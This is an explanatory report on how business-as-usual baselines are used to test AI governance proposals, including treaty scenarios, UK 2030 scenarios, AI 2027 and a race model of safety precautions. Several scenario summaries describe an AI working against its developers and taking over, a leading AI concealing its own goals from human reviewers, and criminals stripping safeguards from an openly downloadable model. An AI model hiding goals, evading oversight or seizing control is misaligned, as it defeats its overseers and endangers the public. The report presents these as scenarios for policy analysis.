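# Testing AI governance proposals against business-as-usual scenarios

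## What a business-as-usual baseline is and what it is for

A business-as-usual baseline describes what would happen if companies, governments and other institutions went on behaving as they do now. People who study how to govern very powerful AI write these baselines before they recommend anything, so that they can test proposals against them. Suppose diplomats draft a treaty under which the United States, China and the European Union agree not to train AI models above a certain size. An analyst testing it first asks what developers and governments would do over the next ten years without a treaty. She then adds the treaty to that scenario, keeping the same companies and rivalries, and asks whether the parties would sign it and whether Washington would keep to the limit if it suspected Beijing of cheating. She also asks whether the danger would recede if both complied, or whether it would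 arrive by a route the treaty leaves open, such as smaller models that have become just as capable.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used something close to this treaty in the scenarios for advanced AI it built in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers defined a multilateral agreement as a binding framework among at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, that restricts the development of models above some threshold of computing power, risk or capability. They made that agreement one of nine yes-or-no variables (another was whether one developer had at least a year's lead over the rest) and kept the combinations that seemed consistent, plausible and relevant to policy. A variable like this lets one compare a world with the agreement to a world without it. To work out who would bring the agreement about and whether it would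 last, the researchers had to write out each future year by year.

### Scenario, forecast, baseline, counterfactual

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario in its *Annex I* glossary (2022) as a plausible description of how the future may develop, given consistent assumptions about the forces that drive it. A scenario describes what follows if its assumptions hold, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will probably happen and can be scored once the date has passed. The CFG researchers considered attaching likelihoods to their scenarios but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to look at each future and at the decisions that lead to it.

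A business-as-usual baseline is a scenario that describes what happens if nobody makes a new intervention of the kind being tested. Analysts compare it with scenarios in which somebody does. Readers take the baseline as roughly what to expect if nobody acts, so an analyst who shows that a treaty improves on a baseline with far-fetched assumptions has shown very little.

A business-as-usual baseline is one in which actors keep their present goals, incentives and institutions. Conditions still change within it, because a company that is racing its competitors today keeps racing them and models keep improving. The forces that drive these changes, such as a developer's fear that a rival will release first or a government's fear of falling behind another government, are the baseline's default dynamics. Sometimes, because of these dynamics, no actor who could change the rules would gain anything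 by moving first. Governance is then deadlocked and stays as it is, while AI capabilities may still be advancing fast.

An analyst also has to decide how much policy to include in the baseline. The IPCC notes that climate researchers have used some reference scenarios with no climate policy and others with the policies in place or planned at the time of the study. A government that writes scenarios for its own use can choose a policy-off convention, in which it leaves out its own future interventions but includes what everyone else does. It then tests its interventions one by one against that baseline.

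A counterfactual is what would happen without one particular intervention, everything else that is on its way included. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of what regulation costs, has had to explain this to officials at some length. The RPC's *Counterfactuals* (2020) warns them that the usual "do nothing" option differs from the status quo. If a proposal affects shipbuilders and shipbuilding is in rapid decline, the decline belongs in the counterfactual. The committee adds that people often use "counterfactual" and "baseline" interchangeably, though the two can come apart. (In Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a consultancy's study of British options for regulating AI, both words share one heading.)

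Two of the committee's cases show that a counterfactual can be correct but useless. Britain's maritime agency wanted to write an international convention on ships' ballast water into British law. It put the cost to business at zero, since shipowners would have to obey the convention anyway in order to trade. The committee asked for a comparison with a world without the convention's requirements, and the initial estimate became £7.4 million a year. In a case about European aviation rules, officials credited the rules with a benefit of £9 billion because they assumed that, otherwise, every other EU country would apply the rules and British aircraft would be grounded. They had to redo that estimate too.

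The right baseline for testing an AI treaty also depends on the question. A government deciding whether to join a treaty that others have already signed needs a baseline in which the treaty exists but that government has not joined, while someone asking whether the treaty is worth having at all needs a baseline with no treaty. An analyst who does not state which question she is asking will probably confuse her readers.

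### Where the method comes from

In 1972 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business people and officials. The report was about how long population and industry could keep growing. The team built a computer model of the world from about a hundred causal links, such as the effect of pollution on life expectancy. They ran it from 1900 to 2100, assuming no great changes in human values or in the way the world's population and capital had developed over the previous hundred years. They called the result the "standard run".

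This baseline scenario ends in collapse. Industry grows until it needs an enormous flow of raw materials. As the mines run down, extracting those materials takes more capital and leaves less for future growth, until investment can no longer keep up with the wear on existing plant. Industry then shrinks, and farming and services shrink with it. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls for lack of food and health care.

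The team then changed one assumption after another and compared each run with the standard one. With twice the resources, pollution stopped growth. They added recycling that cut the need for virgin materials to a quarter, and pollution stopped growth again. When they also cut pollution to a quarter, the world ran short of farmland and food. The model no longer collapsed once they assumed constant population and capital and made six further changes, including longer-lasting machinery. The book remains controversial, and the team themselves thought the dates and quantities so rough that they left the vertical scales off their charts. They defended the exercise by arguing that policymakers already rely on mental models made of intuition and incomplete information, and that written assumptions are at least open to criticism.

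Climate research made the practice routine. Researchers describe a world that adopts no climate policies, estimate its emissions, and then add a policy, often a price on carbon. For some time many of them called such worlds business as usual. The IPCC now reports that the term has become less common, and researchers have disagreed over whether it ever suited the highest-emission baselines. Carbon credits also depend on the comparison. A project such as a wind farm may sell them only if its emission cuts go beyond business as usual, so someone has to establish whether investors would have built it anyway. The IPCC (2014) called this difficult in practice, because the baseline is a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

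Governments do the same on a smaller scale whenever they appraise a law. In its handbook *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), the European Commission instructs its officials to always consider the option of changing nothing and to measure the other options against it. This "no-policy-change" scenario includes the national, European and global measures already in force, and may include Commission proposals that lawmakers have yet to adopt.

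The European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the EU's AI Act, compared options ranging from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to a binding law for every AI system against a baseline with no comprehensive European law on AI. Under that baseline, the EU would still revise its rules on machinery and product safety, new laws on online platforms would cover some uses of AI, and the EU would encourage industry to write its own codes. Officials expected violations of fundamental rights to increase as AI developed. They also expected public opinion to push national governments to legislate separately, which would fragment the single market. Malta already had a voluntary certification scheme, and Denmark had a prototype "data ethics seal".

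Those officials thought market forecasts of strong AI growth were too optimistic for a world without regulation, because the forecasts left out the chance of a public backlash. They cited facial recognition as evidence. In March 2020 one forecaster predicted that the market would grow by 14.5 percent a year. By June, after claims that the systems discriminated, IBM had stopped developing and selling them, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to law enforcement. A baseline therefore has to account for how people will react to a trend as well as the trend itself.

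### New rules and new incentives

The officials who appraised the AI Act were considering products such as recruitment software and medical devices. Much of the recent work on baselines concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for good or ill. Because the stakes are so high, analysts ask both which rule to add and whether any added rule would be enough.

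A governance option is a proposed law, treaty, institution or coordinated practice for steering AI development. Some options add a rule within the present system. A law that obliges companies to test a model before release leaves them competing for the same customers, and governments still hope that their own companies will win; the test is one more cost on the way. A transformative option changes the incentives or institutions behind the baseline. An agreement that let only designated international companies build the most capable models would be one, since a national company could no longer get ahead by building them faster. (The adjective does separate work in the two phrases. A transformative option is one that transforms governance, whatever AI turns out to do.)

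The IPCC makes a similar distinction in climate policy between incremental adaptation, which preserves the essence of a system, and transformational adaptation, which changes its fundamental attributes. It adds that many increments can amount to a transformation. The distinction is just as blurred in AI governance. A testing rule can grow into a licensing system, and an authority that can refuse licences has some power over the AI race.

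*The Limits to Growth* shows why the distinction matters for a test. Every technical fix in the early runs worked as intended, but growth then ran into the next obstacle because what drove it had not changed. A limit on the size of training runs might fail in the same way if developers responded by getting more out of each unit of computing power, though an analyst should check this rather than assume it. If the harm in the baseline comes from careless product releases rather than from a race, an ordinary testing rule may well be enough, and it will be far easier to enact.

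### Adoption, stability, effect

A proposal can fail in different ways, and it helps to check each separately. The actors in the baseline may be unable to get from where they are to the proposal (adoption), the proposal may not last once it is in place (stability), or it may not change the outcome (effect). These categories are this report's own way of ordering the methods, not a standard scheme in the field.

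A voluntary pledge by the five leading AI developers to stop training if a model passes some danger threshold before adequate safeguards exist would be easy to adopt, because signing requires no immediate sacrifice and makes good publicity. The effect could be large if all five kept their word, but the pledge would be unstable. Once a model crosses the threshold, a company that stops while the others continue loses ground, and the danger remains. Universal restraint is then not an equilibrium (a situation in which no actor can do better by changing its own behaviour, given what the others do). CFG's list of events that might shape the future of AI includes a leading company crossing a threshold that should force a pause under its own policy. The researchers thought it very uncertain whether the company would stop or find a way to carry on.

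One remedy is verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The Commission's officials had noticed that no outside body had the power to check compliance with the AI industry's ethical principles. Inspectors and penalties would make the pledge more stable but harder to adopt, since a company willing to sign when nobody can inspect its data centres may refuse when somebody can. Much of the difficulty in designing governance options comes from this trade-off, and an analyst who asks only one of the three questions will miss it.

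Older work with baselines mostly asked what effect a proposal would have if it were adopted. The Limits to Growth (1972) tested a cut in pollution "not because we believe it is politically feasible, given our present institutions", and conceded that its model could not show how to reach the stable world described at the end of the book. When European Commission officials estimate what a law will cost, they set aside how 27 national administrations will apply and enforce it. This is a fair simplification for a law, because a parliament can pass it and courts can enforce it. No comparable authority could impose an AI treaty on its parties. The governments that would have to adopt the treaty and keep to it are the ones whose rivalry drives the baseline, so a test of the treaty must also ask whether they would do so.

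An option that is feasible at the start of a baseline may no longer be feasible ten years later. When the 1972 team delayed the same stabilising policies from 1975 to 2000, the model world used about as many resources in those 25 years as it would have used in 125 years if they had started in 1975.

Even after a governance proposal is successfully adopted, the outcome can depend on whether it remains stable. CFG wrote two endings for a future in which a major AI incident slows development. In "Licensed Utopia", the automation of AI research continues on a steady, controlled path. In "Unstable Pause", competition brings back the scramble for larger models, which may come to resemble an arms race.

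Analysts can pursue the three questions in several ways. They can write a concrete and plausible story in which the proposal works and see where it becomes hard to believe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls this scenario scrutiny. They can also run a role-play, or tabletop, exercise, in which people play companies and governments through a scenario and may refuse to sign. Simple models of incentives are best suited to the question of stability. To judge effect, an analyst can try one proposal in several futures, since a treaty that helps when two countries lead the field may be of little use when ten do.

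## How a baseline for AI is built

Before testing a proposal, an analyst has to describe the world it will enter. For AI, this means deciding how fast the systems improve, who the important actors are, what they want, which institutions they work in, what may change over time, and how one year leads to the next. At each step she holds something constant so that, when she adds the proposal, she can attribute any difference in the outcome to it.

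### The steps

Most baselines start from a capability path, which describes what AI systems can do in each year. Most authors draw this path by extending a trend. CFG's researchers assumed that the computing power used in the largest training run would grow 2.5-fold a year in their slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in their fastest. In every scenario, they assumed this growth would gradually slow because they expected shortages of electricity, chips and data.

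*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI overtakes humans at every task within a few years. For 2025 and 2026, it extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, it forecasts that AI systems will do much of the research that improves AI, which makes extending past trends a poor guide. It expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning progress in getting better performance from a given amount of computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by about a quarter. The multiplier of 3 that the story's leading company reaches in January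 2027 roughly doubles the overall pace.

For most proposals, the analyst assumes the same path of AI capabilities with and without the proposal. Otherwise she could not tell whether a liability law, for example, had helped or AI had turned out weaker in one scenario. If a proposal acts on capabilities directly, as a limit on training runs does, she instead holds constant the factors that produce the path, such as the supply of chips and the returns to research, and works out a new path under the limit.

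The analyst then lists the actors. *AI 2027* calls its leading American company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company is about six months behind. The American and Chinese governments and the Chinese intelligence services also have parts. The analyst fixes these starting distances because they affect what each company can do. A company with a two-year lead can stop for six months of safety tests and stay ahead, but a company with a three-month lead would lose its position.

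In a business-as-usual baseline, the actors' goals and institutions also stay as they are. Companies want customers and investors, governments want growth and security, and regulators keep their current powers and staff. An analyst who lets a government become wiser partway through builds better governance into the baseline and so underrates any proposal designed to produce it.

Actors with constant goals can still change their decisions when their beliefs change. In *AI 2027*, China's leader mistrusts software companies and prefers factories until the middle of 2026, when advisers persuade him that the country can no longer ignore the AI race, and he starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. One can read this as a leader who still wants a strong China but has a new belief about AI. An analyst who could not explain the decision by something like a new belief would have changed the actor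 to get the events the scenario needed.

The hardest part of building a baseline is deciding which policies can change. A baseline in which no government does anything new for ten years is implausible, since governments respond to disasters and to voters. But if every government can do whatever seems sensible, the baseline may already contain the proposal being tested. Before writing the baseline, the analyst therefore needs a rule for which policy changes to include.

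Finally, the analyst develops the scenario one period at a time, asking what each actor would do, working out the consequences, and starting the next period from there. CFG's researchers drafted their scenarios year by year because they thought a single year could change the strategic landscape. The way actors respond to pressure stays constant across periods. If fear of a rival makes a company cut short its safety tests in 2027, the same fear should have that effect in 2029 unless something in the scenario has removed it.

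### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which supports the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser, worked backwards, choosing several possible states of the world in 2030 and then writing stories that led to them. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains the first set, which the office developed hurriedly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November.

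The office worked with more than 70 experts to collect 27 uncertain factors and group them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

The office then compared each outcome with the outcomes on the other axes and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, a method it calls morphological analysis. One incompatible pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can each still go either way. Thirteen futures remained, and experts voted to choose the five most diverse and interesting. They did not vote on likelihood, so their selection does not show how probable the five scenarios are.

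CFG used the same technique on a larger scale. Its researchers listed 25 factors and dropped those, such as a global economic crisis, that mainly cause other factors on the list, and those, such as job losses, that mainly result from them. That left the nine yes-or-no variables, which allow 512 combinations. One incompatible pair of values rules out 128 of these.

At that scale, each judgement about which developments can occur together matters a great deal. CFG's researchers ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise see AI as a top security priority. They also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They wanted to limit the number of scenarios and considered futures with misuse more important to policymakers, though they did not think the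 excluded futures unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose warnings, but it makes the set a poor baseline for testing a ban on downloadable models, because it excludes the futures in which the ban would be unnecessary.

They also ruled out futures in which one developer was a year ahead of everyone else but the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless a multilateral agreement was in place. Taken literally, this rule also removed futures in which a Chinese developer was a year ahead of everyone else without such an agreement.

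The UK Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. There are now six uncertainties, because the office treats job losses separately from the use of AI, and each has a scale from 1 to 5. The office started from its five existing scenarios rather than from the 64 possible combinations of extremes. It rewrote them all and replaced one with a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It then grouped the five by three capability trajectories. If progress slows, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. If progress continues, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. If it takes off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all of them.

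| Scenario | Progress to 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

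A score of 1 marks the lowest outcome the office found plausible for 2030, which can still be far above today's level. In Slow Burn, which scores 1 for capability, AI writes nearly all code and progress slows only after 2028. A score of 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and everyone can afford the best systems.

The pairs that share a trajectory hold capability constant while other things vary. For example, AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and overall unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies serve most users, British firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. An official can compare the two to see how much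 of the damage comes from how firms and markets respond to AI.

The office wrote both sets under a policy-off rule, which excludes only new interventions by the British government. In Take-Off, for example, the US government has formed a partnership with its leading companies that controls access to the best systems, and the Chinese government has nationalised its AI sector. Officials who test a British law against Take-Off therefore have to ask what it would add when both governments have already intervened.

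The rule makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast would be. Most of the experts the office consulted in 2023 thought that governments would have to intervene to bring the risks under control, so it deliberately left out largely benign scenarios. It also conceded that nobody should expect the government to do nothing until 2030, and it warned against reading the scenarios as predictions for Britain.

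The boundary between the baseline and the proposal being tested is also hard to keep. In the scenario Augmented Growth, allies including the EU and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have agreed on international safety standards. Britain is a Five Eyes member, so it presumably helped to write them. Officials who used this scenario to test a plan for British leadership on AI standards would find that part of the plan had already succeeded.

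The Government Office for Science declined to say how likely any of the scenarios is. It distinguishes risk, where one can calculate odds, from deep uncertainty, where more data would not settle them. This choice has some merit, since any probability given for Take-Off would have rested on opinion, and a low one would have given busy officials a reason to skip the scenario. But a department needs at least a rough idea of the odds to decide how much of its budget to spend on preparing for Take-Off, so readers have to estimate them themselves.

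The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would become highly capable, reasoning that what matters for the health service is how Britain deploys and governs AI and captures its value. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and set aside the two scenarios in which progress slows. It also redefined the other uncertainties for its own purposes, so that global cooperation, for example, became partly a question of whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. Its officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the results were credible. Assuming high capability may well have been the right choice for health policy, but the office had declined to make that assumption.

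The office recommends three exercises to departments. In backcasting, officials pick the future they want for 2030 and work back to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run a policy through all five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change now to keep it working. In the third exercise, they imagine a shock. For example, developers and governments might agree on safety checks that then fail because nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. The office hopes that departments will treat the scenarios as a shared baseline. If the Treasury and the Home Office each wrote its own scenarios, ministers could not tell whether two policies conflicted or were only based on different assumptions.

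### *AI 2027*: one story with two endings

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, without scenario axes. The team started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked "what would happen next", wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that each step was the team's best guess at the most likely continuation.

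This method has the great advantage that readers can say exactly where they disagree. Someone who doubts that China would nationalise its AI research in 2026 can point to the passage and write a different one. The authors encouraged this, and planned to offer prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also wanted people to be able to check, years later, who had been right. (Kokotajlo has since written that things seem to be moving somewhat slower than in the story, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.)

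A chain of likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. By its own account, AI 2027 depicts one of many possible futures, and the progress it describes for 2027 might plausibly go about five times slower or faster. It gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but the median estimates behind it were somewhat later.

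The story splits late in 2027, when China is close behind OpenBrain and the company's researchers find signs that their most advanced system is working against them. In the race ending, the company keeps using the system, and AI eventually takes over and kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, it stops using the system, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humans stay in control, but power rests with a small committee of officials and executives. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the team's later work, summarise the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

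Using the race ending of *AI 2027* as the baseline for its slowdown ending probably makes the decision to slow down look better than it should. The endings have roughly the same premises and differ in one decision, as a clean comparison requires, but the *AI 2027* team wrote them differently. The race ending is a forecast, written without aiming at any particular outcome. The team wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome, and it went through several iterations. They did not present either ending as a recommendation, and have since described what they think should happen in a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

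*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it includes what its authors expected the US and other governments to do. An American official using it to test a new law would first have to identify what the US government already does in the scenario and remove anything that overlaps with the law. British officials can skip most of this work when they use the British scenarios.

### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a simpler approach he called nearcasting. The analyst assumes that the key events, above all the arrival of transformative AI, happen in a world otherwise much like today's, and then asks what people should do. The name comes from nowcasting, in which forecasters project who would win an election held today. This is easier than projecting who will win the eventual election.

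Karnofsky's nearcast is about an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to believe they could build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems by rewarding behaviour that people approve of, and researchers still understand little of what goes on inside them. AI has more commercial uses than today, but the economy is not yet growing explosively. Magma can also delay a release by six to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe system in the meantime.

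In the steps above, an analyst holds goals and institutions constant while conditions evolve around them. In a nearcast, she also holds most of the conditions constant. Karnofsky acknowledged that this is unrealistic in at least one respect, since a world that looks like today's but is a year away from transformative AI would face more abrupt change than he really expected. He still thought the exercise worthwhile. If transformative AI comes soon, the assumption that little else has changed will be roughly correct. People will also have the least time to think in that case, so thinking in advance is most useful then. Analysts can also repeat the exercise every few years and perhaps learn from how their advice changes.

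He acknowledged that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. A more specific difficulty is that scenarios differ in how long the leading company can pause. Magma could pause for a year without necessarily losing its lead, whereas OpenBrain would lose its lead because its rivals are three to nine months behind. An analyst would probably find a voluntary one-year pause stable in Magma's world and unstable in OpenBrain's, although in both worlds a company is close to building transformative AI with methods similar to today's. She would need evidence about how far behind the competitors really are, which she can look for today.

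### Whether there is a business as usual

In 2025, CFG published five scenarios with two endings each, sorted mainly by whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many lead the field. CFG's *The future of AI* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". It argues that even without superintelligence, widespread use of existing AI could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions, and that many people underestimate how strongly societies might resist.

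CFG claims that life will not go on much as before. That could be true even if companies and governments keep behaving as they do now, which is all that business as usual means in a baseline. The claim is also stronger than one of CFG's own scenarios supports. In Plateau, AI developers run short of good training data and investors lose interest. In the scenario's "bright winter" ending, people adapt at a comfortable pace, and by 2029 many of them see AI as one more tool. In the other ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful model that anyone can download. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them in a wave of ransomware attacks on retailers, logistics networks and local governments. So CFG's researchers found a fairly ordinary future plausible enough to include, though they did not think slow progress guaranteed it.

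Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, treat the ordinary future as the most likely one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into useful products and getting those products adopted. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology and are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. On this view existing institutions have time to respond, so Narayanan and Kapoor favour making them more resilient over taking drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

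The 2026 evidence collected by the Government Office for Science gives some support to both sides, because individuals have taken up AI quickly and firms slowly. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, after growing more than four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions did once they had passed 100 million. About one British firm in four uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests mostly on organisations, so the figures for firms are the better test of it, and so far they support it.

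How much organisations let AI do without asking permission matters more for governance. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, examined more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing number of new finance interfaces let AI make transfers and trades as well as read and analyse data. This is some evidence against the idea that caution will keep people in charge, though a growing supply of such tools does not show that banks rely on them.

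The British scenarios don't closely match the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which adoption is slow even if capabilities keep improving. In the 2026 set, only Slow Burn has very low adoption, and capabilities slow down there too. The office acknowledges that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but says it generally assumed the opposite. Its 2023 set came closer with Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had the top score for capability and a 2 for use, but its models were dangerous and open to anyone. In 2026 the office merged that scenario into Take-Off, where adoption scores 4. An official who wants to test a policy against slow adoption now has to build her own baseline, for instance by combining the capabilities of Augmented Growth with the cautious organisations of Slow Burn.

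### One law against different baselines

Suppose the British government is considering a law requiring a named, qualified person to approve every major decision an AI system makes in a hospital, a bank or the electricity grid.

Under slow diffusion, AI could do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, but organisations would restrict it for fear of lawsuits and public anger. Parliament would probably pass the law easily, since many voters are suspicious of AI and careful hospitals already have doctors approve treatments. The law would also last, because few organisations would gain much by evading it. It would help because the doctors who approve treatments have years of practice and can recognise a bad recommendation. Much of this benefit would have come without the law, so it deserves credit only for the improvement at careless hospitals, which makes it modest, but it is cheap and worth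 having.

The verdict is different under Take-Off. In that scenario, people still nominally approve important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they can barely understand, and the leading AI system has concealed goals of its own. Every hospital and bank could obey the law without changing anything it does, so the law would not reduce the main danger. It could even make matters worse if ministers counted it as a safeguard. Firms in countries without such a law would also make decisions faster, and British firms would press Parliament to weaken it. An analyst who took this baseline seriously would instead look at which systems are allowed to connect to the grid or the payment system.

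In CFG's Plateau scenario, criminals use modified AI models to carry out a wave of ransomware attacks. The law would do nothing about these attacks because it covers the hospital's AI but not the criminals' models. AI progress in the scenario is modest by CFG's standards, so this weakness doesn't depend on AI becoming highly capable.

Slow diffusion and Take-Off differ on whether the person who approves a decision can still judge it. Officials could test this well before 2030 by planting errors in AI recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Counting how often reviewers overrule the system would be less informative, because a falling number could mean either that the system had improved or that the reviewers had stopped checking.

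## Why baselines so often end in deadlock

In many baselines for transformative AI, the systems improve every year and nobody manages to put binding limits on them. Governments usually act in these scenarios. In the British scenario Take-Off, for example, Washington and Beijing both intervene heavily, but each move helps one country compete and none brings the two closer to an agreement.

Governance today looks similar. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe that governance activity has accelerated, but that most efforts deal with transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Few try to constrain how developers build the most capable systems or how armies use them. Many new laws and summits can therefore coexist with deadlock over rules that would oblige rival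 developers and rival states to hold back.

Some of this deadlock comes from the analyst's assumptions, because holding goals and institutions constant leaves out many of the things that might end it. But the deadlock also has causes she can check against the real world, in the competition between developers and in the institutions that might restrain them.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how developers who all fear a disaster can still cause one. The paper was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

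In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, earning the team a profit, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk.

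A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams, or how much a team minds losing compared with how much it minds a disaster. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams, and suppose that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by D and that both know it. The leader chooses a safety level s. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D, and it will go no lower than it must, since it would bear the risk itself. It compares two payoffs:

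- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e), or s − se.
- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability just under s − D, and it then gets 1. Its expected payoff is almost s − D.

The runner-up gains from overtaking only if D is smaller than se, so the leader can keep its position as long as its safety s is at most D/e. It has no reason to choose less safety, because a disaster would ruin it too, so it chooses exactly D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − D/e, or zero once the lead D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, explaining only that the runner-up's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

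With a lead of 0.2, the numbers are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Runner-up's payoff if it stays behind | Runner-up's payoff if it overtakes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

The two payoffs are equal in every row because the leader has taken exactly as much safety as it can afford.

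In the middle row, if the leader could be completely safe, its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.6. But if the leader did this on its own, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and collect almost 0.8 instead of 0.6. The leader would expect this and cut its precautions again. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team lowers its safety slightly in response to the others until none can gain by changing. This equilibrium is a deadlock because whichever team moves first towards safety loses by it.

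### What a proposal would have to change

Anyone testing a proposal against a baseline like this can ask which part of the calculation it alters.

A larger lead makes the leader safer. At e = 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. A government might try to widen its companies' lead by restricting a rival's access to chips. But the restrictions may also raise e by making the rival mind losing more. If they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so a disaster becomes more likely.

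Lowering the stakes of losing works just as well, since only the ratio of D to e matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the profits of powerful AI would also lower e, but only if rivals believed it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams makes disaster more likely because it shrinks the average gap between the top two. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum and e are both 1, two teams have an average gap of a third and a 67 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is a sixth and the chance of disaster is 83 percent. This is an argument for mergers, and for asking whether a proposal would draw new competitors into the race.

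Knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and the maximum capability is 2. If neither team knows either team's capability, the formulas give no chance of disaster. The chance is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows nothing has little to gain from cutting a precaution, because the cut will probably not decide the race, while a team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut. Complete ignorance is always safest, but the order of the other two cases can reverse. With a maximum of 1 and e at 0.5, the chance is 56 percent with private knowledge and 42 percent with full knowledge.

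In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively in that state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers today publish test scores with every major release, so they are much nearer to the case of full knowledge, and no policy is likely to return them to ignorance.

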